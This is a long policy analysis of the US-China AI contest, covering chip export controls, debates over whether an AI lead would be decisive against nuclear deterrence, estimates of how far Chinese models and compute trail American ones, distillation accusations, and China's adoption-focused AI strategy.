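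In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to serve both aims with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system that gave close allies easy access, limited access for most other countries and continued to deny it to China. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Companies and allied governments protested against the rule, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

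The new administration repeatedly changed its policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the chip, which suggests that a government determined to become self-sufficient may try to prevent such dependence.

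In November 2025 the USCC asked Congress to move the other way. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission wanted a "policy of denial" for certain chips to replace the "presumption of denial", which leaves officials room to make exceptions. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) also proposed a single agency for export controls and sanctions. A month later President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is several times as powerful as the H20, if the government received 25 percent. BIS began considering licences case by case in January 2026. The payment is hard to reconcile with keeping dangerous chips from China, since it does not make them safer, or with winning over the customers Washington hoped to attract, since it makes harmless chips less attractive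 to them.

The controls covered chip shipments, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. This loophole led to the next change. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, saying it had heard from senior levels of the government, and that he told Congress the company had broken no trade laws.

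BIS released a new rule days after the resignation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains it. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than are in the clusters that train frontier models. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. It also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying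 American companies, and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". The administration was less united. President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China, and said he understood both sides. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Both ideas of winning remained after the change, since BIS also promised in the announcement to promote "the global adoption of American technology" while keeping sensitive technology from misuse.

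Nvidia also stopped shipping the Hopper chips it had licences for, the generation that includes the H20 and H200. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in China in the third quarter, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026).

#### Have the controls worked?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, called China's gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to US export controls. It found that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still lagged behind American ones, and that China's army was trying hard to get Nvidia's best. Part of the gap would exist without the controls, because Chinese factories were already behind before 2022, though the controls on chip-making tools have also slowed their progress.

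Chinese companies confirm that the shortage hurts. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and mainly blamed limited computing power. He also said that a redesign had made the model 55 times as efficient as two months earlier, as Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. Yan was promoting the model and had reason to overstate the gain, but both statements can be true, because the controls can hold a company back while also giving it a reason to economise on computing power.

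The controls on training may matter less for other parts of the contest, such as manufacturing. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by USCC researchers, warns that open models reduce the compute a factory needs to use AI well. China could therefore gather industrial data and build an advantage in manufacturing even if the controls succeeded completely.

The USCC's newest proposal would apply whichever aim Washington preferred. Exporters would have to prove that selling advanced AI chips to China did not divert scarce manufacturing capacity, memory or packaging from American needs, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). When factories are full, chips made for China leave fewer for American buyers. This argument does not depend on predictions about AGI, but it would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand.

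### Would a lead be decisive?

The strongest version of the must-win case assumes that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". That would take much more than having the best economy or even the best army.

The usual route to such an advantage is an intelligence explosion. Suppose two countries progress at the same speed and one is three months ahead. The leader automates its AI research and starts to move ten times as fast. When its rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made thirty months' worth of ordinary progress. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap in technology is much larger than before. The leader would have to use its advantage within those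 three months, or use it to hold the rival back. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the second possibility, in which the leader interferes with its rival's AI development while building up economic, industrial and then military superiority.

The factor of ten in this example is arbitrary. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI's large role in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this acceleration. The hardware and electricity bottlenecks that Arbel and Tokson describe could still keep the factor low. Even if software improved extremely fast, the leader would still have to turn its designs into power over another state.

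#### Fearon's objection

Fearon argues that AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. The country ahead in AI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads and destroy them at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even with a very capable AI, the attacker would have no good way to estimate the chance of success. The defender could add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. A near-perfect defence would be even harder to achieve, because the rival could use missiles that change course, underwater drones, or bombs smuggled into the country in advance. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered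 torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

North Korea, for example, has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. If Fearon is right, even enormous growth from AGI would not let the United States dictate to China on matters China considers vital, or the reverse.

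The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the opposite view, that AGI's first-mover advantage is so large that nuclear deterrence fails and each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. That conclusion assumes the advantage that Fearon gives concrete reasons to doubt. But Fearon's argument is limited too, because he sets aside capabilities such as mass mind control on the grounds that nobody could plan against them, while people who expect superintelligence expect it to have capabilities they cannot foresee.

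Fearon's argument also allows the winner large gains. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and the ability to dominate all of them would be an enormous gain even if it fell short of complete world domination. He accepts that AGI could help an attacker seize less vital territory, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. If only one side could disable its enemy's communications, its conventional forces could become much stronger, at least briefly. These are good reasons for Washington not to fall behind, but they support the 2021 commission's cumulative argument better than they support a crash programme to reach AGI first.

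#### Theft and the nuclear monopoly

A country that leads in AI also has to protect its lead from theft. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that witnesses at a House hearing in June 2026 said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing and that AI was now a target. Others at the hearing warned against broad measures aimed at Chinese people. The House chairmen claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right, speeding up American AI development without better security partly speeds up China's too. Aschenbrenner made the same complaint about American laboratories. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model at scale, which is another argument for chip controls.

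The United States has held a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon before, as the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had given the Soviets American designs, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. American intelligence had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953.

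The comparison is imperfect. The American arsenal was small, perhaps 50 bombs in mid-1948, and bombs do not help design better bombs. President Truman could have stopped the Soviet programme only by going to war, whereas an AI that could quietly sabotage a rival's laboratories would give its owner another option. Another difference weakens the must-win case, because China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had none when it defied the United States.

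#### The risk of preventive attack

A state that expects AI to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage may attack to prevent it. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's 1995 explanation of war. Two states can usually find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. But a state that is about to become far stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the bargain, so the other may attack before the balance shifts. Delaney thinks this creates a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence.

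Fearon himself doubts that leaders would plan a nuclear first strike for this reason, and worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. Karl Mueller, another contributor to RAND's collection, points out that beliefs can matter more than capabilities. If Chinese leaders thought an American laboratory was close to neutralising their nuclear deterrent, they might act even if it was not. They would also have options well short of war, such as cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. Washington might struggle to prove who was responsible, which would make it hard to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation.

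The belief that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage makes winning seem most urgent, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who holds it should also expect a race to raise the risk of great-power war. Some of the must-win camp have accepted part of this argument. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Schmidt, writing with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, still argued for controlling chips and making more of them at home. But they rejected a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expected China to sabotage it rather than accept defeat.

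## The case that the race is already lost or already won

People who argue that the United States must win the AI race assume that it still can. But since 2018, prominent technologists and officials have said that China has won or soon will, that the United States is too far ahead to catch, or that Europe has lost. Several of them gave reasons specific enough to check.

### Predictions of a Chinese victory

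Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, made the most detailed case in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He expected China to "soon match or even overtake the United States". In his view, researchers had already made the great discovery, deep learning, and the remaining work was to apply it. He argued that this work would favour China because it had many competent engineers, tough entrepreneurs, a supportive government and, above all, abundant data from hundreds of millions of people who shopped, travelled and paid by phone.

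Lee also estimated how the two countries shared the lead in four kinds of AI, and how they would share it five years later:

| Kind of AI | 2018 (US–China) | Lee's forecast for 2023 | The position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet services, such as recommendations | 50–50 | 40–60 | American companies were copying TikTok's video feed |
| Business uses, such as lending decisions | 90–10 | 70–30 | American companies still led |
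| Perception, such as face recognition | 40–60 | 20–80 | Chinese companies were leading suppliers |
| Autonomous machines, such as cars | 90–10 | 50–50 | Driverless taxis ran in both countries |

Lee did well on these rows, although nobody can really measure a split of 60 to 40. But his table did not cover language models, which became the centre of the contest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These models learn mostly from public text, so records of Chinese shoppers were little help, and the age of discovery had clearly not ended. In March 2025 Lee, who by then ran a Chinese AI company, told Reuters that China was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in certain areas.

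*Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, repeated Allison's 2019 warning. It called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor", citing, among other things, its population, its data and its output of computer scientists. It also proposed a strategy for staying ahead. Schmidt's estimates then swung widely. In May 2024 he said the United States led by two or three years, and that December he said China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

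Nicolas Chaillan went further after resigning as the US Air Force's first chief software officer. He told the Financial Times in October 2021 that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". He blamed slow bureaucracy, weak cyber defences, long debates about AI ethics and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. He soon clarified that he meant this would happen if the country did not wake up. The period he gave ends in 2036 at the earliest. He also said that China already led in AI and cyber capabilities, but in 2026 the best American models were ahead of the best Chinese open-weight ones on cyber tests. Google and other leading American companies have also taken Pentagon contracts since his interview.

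Nvidia chief Jensen Huang made the best-known prediction in November 2025, when he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race," according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Huang complained that American states might produce 50 new sets of rules. Nolan (2025) lists Western cynicism, export restrictions and China's easier access to energy among his other reasons, and *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) adds China's research talent. Hours later, Huang said in a statement issued by Nvidia that China was "nanoseconds behind America" (Quartz, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*). Nolan noted that Huang might have a vested interest, and export controls cost Nvidia sales.

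A month later Huang compared how fast the two countries build. An American data centre took about three years, he said, while the Chinese could build a hospital in a weekend. But in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took only 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) also quoted Huang as saying that China's energy capacity was growing "straight up", but that Nvidia was "generations ahead" in chips. He gave no date for China's victory, so nobody can prove him wrong, but a year later Chinese models were still behind American ones.

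### Claims of an American victory

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closest to declaring that the United States has won. "We're an AI superpower. China is second, they are trailing substantially," he told reporters in May 2026, according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. He had been more generous to China earlier that month, in a CNBC interview excerpted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). He announced talks between "the two AI superpowers" and said China was willing to have them because America was in the lead.

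Bessent did not describe a finished race in his other remarks that spring either. The Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reported that in April he praised Anthropic's new Mythos model and dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly. But he put the American lead at three to six months, which a commentary in the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* called "barely a lead at all". In June he named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website.

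The argument from compute is stronger than Bessent's arguments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about 9 to 1 and considers it the country's real lead. A rival can erase a research lead of a few months overnight by stealing or distilling a model, but it cannot copy a data centre in the same way. More computing power also lets its owner run more experiments, and more AI systems to conduct them.

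A lead in compute produces a smaller lead in research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, so each doubling of compute would speed up research by about 40 percent. Deployment gains more from extra compute, because nine times the compute can run about nine times as many AI workers.

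Parrack uses these figures to argue that the United States has room to slow down, not that it has already won. In *The Compute Coalition*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also expect computing infrastructure to shape the balance of power, but they say democracies have only a "narrow window to pull ahead".

### How far behind Chinese models are

Open-weight models make the easiest comparison, because anyone can test them and the best ones are Chinese. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to have matched its score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and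 its successor, Fable 5.2, led by then with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 93-day lag is a snapshot. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Over a longer period the lag has changed little. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, estimated the lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*).

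Some tests show a wider gap:

- **Unfamiliar problems:** *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the models may have met the questions in training.
- **Visual reasoning:** Epoch AI found that open models trailed by about seven months at judging photographs of furniture assembly.
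- **Cybersecurity:** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level of the best closed models of six or seven months before.

Government testers have found a somewhat narrower gap in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged the older GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model from December 2025 in overall ability but to one from February 2026 in cyber ability.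 By its tests, the Chinese model was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general, the reverse of what Epoch AI found.

A model can be months behind the leading models and still be dangerous. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

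#### What a lag in months means

The same lag in months can mean a larger gap in ability when models are improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the task length closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. If that length doubled every 2.2 months, the same lag would mean tasks four times as long.

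Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because a follower can copy methods that already work only until it reaches the frontier, and then it has to find its own.

#### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons use models that the public can test, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in August. The American lead would appear to be three months when it was actually seven. The hidden part of the lead matters most if AI speeds up AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to develop its successor.

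Companies may hold models back for reasons such as safety testing, the cost of serving customers, and fear of distillation. Parrack notes that OpenAI cancelled one release in 2026 over safety concerns. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, and some don't publish the weights of their best ones. But they have less compute than American companies to develop models in private, and more need to attract users by publishing quickly. Public comparisons therefore probably understate the American lead, though outsiders cannot say by how much. Dan Wang, a writer on China at the Hoover Institution, puts the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

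### Chips, electricity and people

China is much further behind in computing power than in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Horinger, one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

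A country could make up for small sites by having many of them, so chip production is a better guide to the future than site size. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. They rate Huawei's newest chip at a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, which gives Nvidia's output roughly 25 times the total performance of Huawei's. This ratio depends heavily on how the chips are rated, and would be about 13 with the ratings Cottier and Bye use for Huawei's previous model and the B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, mainly because it cannot get the machines that print the densest circuits.

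The gap in the computing power each country can use is smaller, at seven to one by Wang's figure and nine to one by Parrack's. Chinese companies make up part of the difference with American chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* cites Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. It also cites research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that chips rented abroad supply a quarter. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China.

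Electricity is China's clearest advantage. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe how its building boom could help it narrow the AI gap. But China uses its cheap power partly to make up for worse chips. Epoch AI put Colossus 2, in the United States, at 946 megawatts in September 2026, while Cottier and Bye estimate 286 megawatts for the four AI buildings at Horinger, in China, one of which is not yet running. Horinger needs about three times as much power as Colossus 2 for each unit of computing. Power would become a decisive advantage if the United States had chips it could not power, or if China had enough good chips to use its surplus electricity.

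China trains more top AI researchers than it keeps. MacroPolo found that 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. Wang attributes this flow to higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. The flow may be weakening. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

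*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese open-weight models made up 17 percent of downloads from the main public library in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may download a model once and serve millions of people, while a student may download ten and use none. Download counts also leave out closed models, which earn most of the revenue. The two countries' shares are not independent either, because American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread, as *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out.

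### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and investors and politicians briefly took it as proof that China had caught up. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free download in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and others repeated the phrase.

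R1 was a real achievement. DeepSeek gave a language model problems in mathematics and programming, let it write many attempts at each, and used a program to reward those with the right answer. The model learned to reason at length and to check its own work. DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights, which OpenAI had not done for o1. Raschka's figure of 130 days is the exact time between the preview release of o1 and the release of R1.

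The cost caused much of the alarm. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million. It kept the cost down partly by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each word or word fragment. Many people compared the $5.6 million with American companies' total spending, although DeepSeek had said its figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei, who was arguing for tighter chip controls, wrote that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older at a much lower cost, which was about what one would expect given that costs fall every year.

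Comparing DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik is a poor argument for a Chinese victory, since the United States landed people on the Moon after Sputnik surprised it. The comparison is also inexact, because the Soviet Union launched Sputnik before the United States had put anything into orbit, while DeepSeek came second, though quickly and cheaply. Investors expected Nvidia to sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer, but companies used the savings to build and run more AI, and by October 2025 Nvidia was worth $5 trillion. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and grew afterwards.

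### The distillation accusations

Within days of the market fall, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1, using 800,000 examples to teach reasoning to smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. Distilling a competitor's closed model can require false accounts, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build rival products and don't sell to users in China.

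In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

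DeepSeek had answered the charge about R1 in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. Its researchers wrote that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they had not deliberately added such answers in the final stage of V3's basic training. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation more generally as a standard technique, according to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is common and no law forbids it as such, although that does not excuse false accounts.

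It is harder to establish how much China's progress depends on distillation. Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The volumes that Anthropic reported are large enough to matter, given what DeepSeek achieved with 800,000 examples. But distillation cannot explain methods that Chinese laboratories invented, such as some of DeepSeek's ways of saving compute. American companies and officials are now trying to stop distillation, which provides a better test of its importance. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months under that crackdown and the chip controls. If the gap stays near three or four months, distillation was probably less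 important than Washington thinks.

### Why gaps close and why they widen

Followers can make progress more cheaply than leaders. Besides distilling models, they can read published methods and skip the experiments that failed. They can also hire people who know what worked, as Tencent did in 2025 when it made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Scarcity also pushes them to economise.

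Publishing weights can even help a company cope with a shortage of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights could let other companies run the model on their own machines, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. This helps the model spread, but it does not give Moonshot the compute to train the next one.

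If compute alone set the pace, the American lead should have grown steadily. At Parrack's factor of 1.9, a leading American laboratory would pull ahead by almost another year of Chinese progress every year. The gap between released models has instead stayed at about three to four months since early 2025. Either Chinese laboratories are cancelling much of the advantage by cheaply imitating American models, or American laboratories are keeping it in models they have not released. The public record is not enough to tell which.

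Recursive self-improvement could end this balance. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a dispute over whether "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors unaided, would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a decisive lead, while Huang's side sees self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. If it did give a decisive lead, compute would matter more than it does now because it would run the AI researchers as well as their experiments, and a follower would have less time to copy each model before the next one replaced it.

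Rhodium Group also estimated how the compute gap might develop under two American policies. Each ratio compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China expands chip production well | 2030, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to American chips through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
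| Enforce controls on smuggling, renting and sales | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Rhodium Group thinks a mixed outcome between the two is most likely. The United States stays ahead in every case, but a lead of 3 to 1 would have very different consequences from a lead of 17 to 1. The size of the lead depends on decisions Washington has not settled and on Chinese factories that are still unfinished.

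### What a decided race would look like

A lead decides the race only if the rival cannot catch up. That could happen if the leader is so far ahead that copying no longer helps the rival, or if the leader has used its lead to stop the rival, as a decisive strategic advantage would allow. No lead can decide the contest for economic gains, because that contest has no end point.

China meets neither condition. Its best open-weight models have trailed American ones on every general comparison since 2024, and it can't use its surplus electricity for AI without more and better chips. China does lead in open-weight models, but a company can switch models far more easily than it can replace a telephone network, and Amazon's Ergo has given American customers another choice.

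The American lead in models doesn't meet them either. A lead of three or four months, or even nine, is about as long as a competent follower has needed to catch up with each step. The lead in chips is a much better candidate. Somala and Bye don't expect China to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and distillation can't copy a factory the way it can copy a model. But chips are an input, and the value of a large lead in them depends on how AI research works over the next few years. If full self-improvement arrives before 2030 and benefits from computing power as strongly as Anthropic expects, the United States may already hold the decisive advantage in the race to build superintelligence. If the effects are gradual, or if copying stays easy, the United States could have many times China's computing power in 2030 and still be only a few months ahead.

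## The case that China is running a different contest

A lead in the race to superintelligence matters less if the supposed rival isn't racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China wasn't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his judgement that the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction".

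In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI but deny that China is trying to reach AGI first. They write that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that the top leaders have not made AGI a national target. On their account, the companies racing each other to AGI are American. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, although the rhetoric had moved in that direction.

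Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that Chinese companies are competing instead on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. One way to improve efficiency is quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter but only 50 at 4 bits, so it can run on fewer or cheaper chips. The physical products Chan describes include robots, driverless taxis and a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant operates other apps by itself.

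### Why adoption might matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the 2018 study of China's AI plan, has since developed a theory under which this would be a sensible way to compete. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that over several decades the advantage goes to the country that spreads a technology most widely, and not, as is commonly thought, to the one that dominates the newest industries and collects the profits. His theory concerns technologies such as electricity, which are useful almost everywhere, but only after businesses reorganise around them. American power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, and factories did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, after they had replaced their central steam engines with a separate motor for each machine. How widely a country spreads such a technology depends, in his view, on how many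 ordinary engineers it trains.

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, the most scientific industry of the time, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, so many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this to American companies using computers in far more industries.

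A short lead in inventing AI can matter less than how widely a country uses it. Suppose AI would raise a country's output by 20 percent if every business used it well. One country gets the best models a year before another, but after ten years only half its economy uses them well, so its output rises by 10 percent. In the second country, 90 percent of the economy uses them well by then, so output rises by 18 percent.

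Ding's theory rests on only three cases, and in all of them people had to adopt the technology themselves. AI that can rewrite a company's software and train its staff might spread much faster than electric motors did. Recursive self-improvement could also turn a short lead in invention into a long one before diffusion had time to matter. The theory is therefore a good guide to the economic contest but a much weaker one to a race for superintelligence.

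The theory also doesn't imply that China will win the economic contest. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to DigiChina's forum on the 2026 five-year plan, cites a Chinese state-backed estimate that about 28 percent of potential users in China use cloud computing, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. China does better at deploying machines. Angela Zhang, another contributor, counts driverless taxis in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China.

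### The plans of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which called for the use of AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council aimed for adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals and agents" to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

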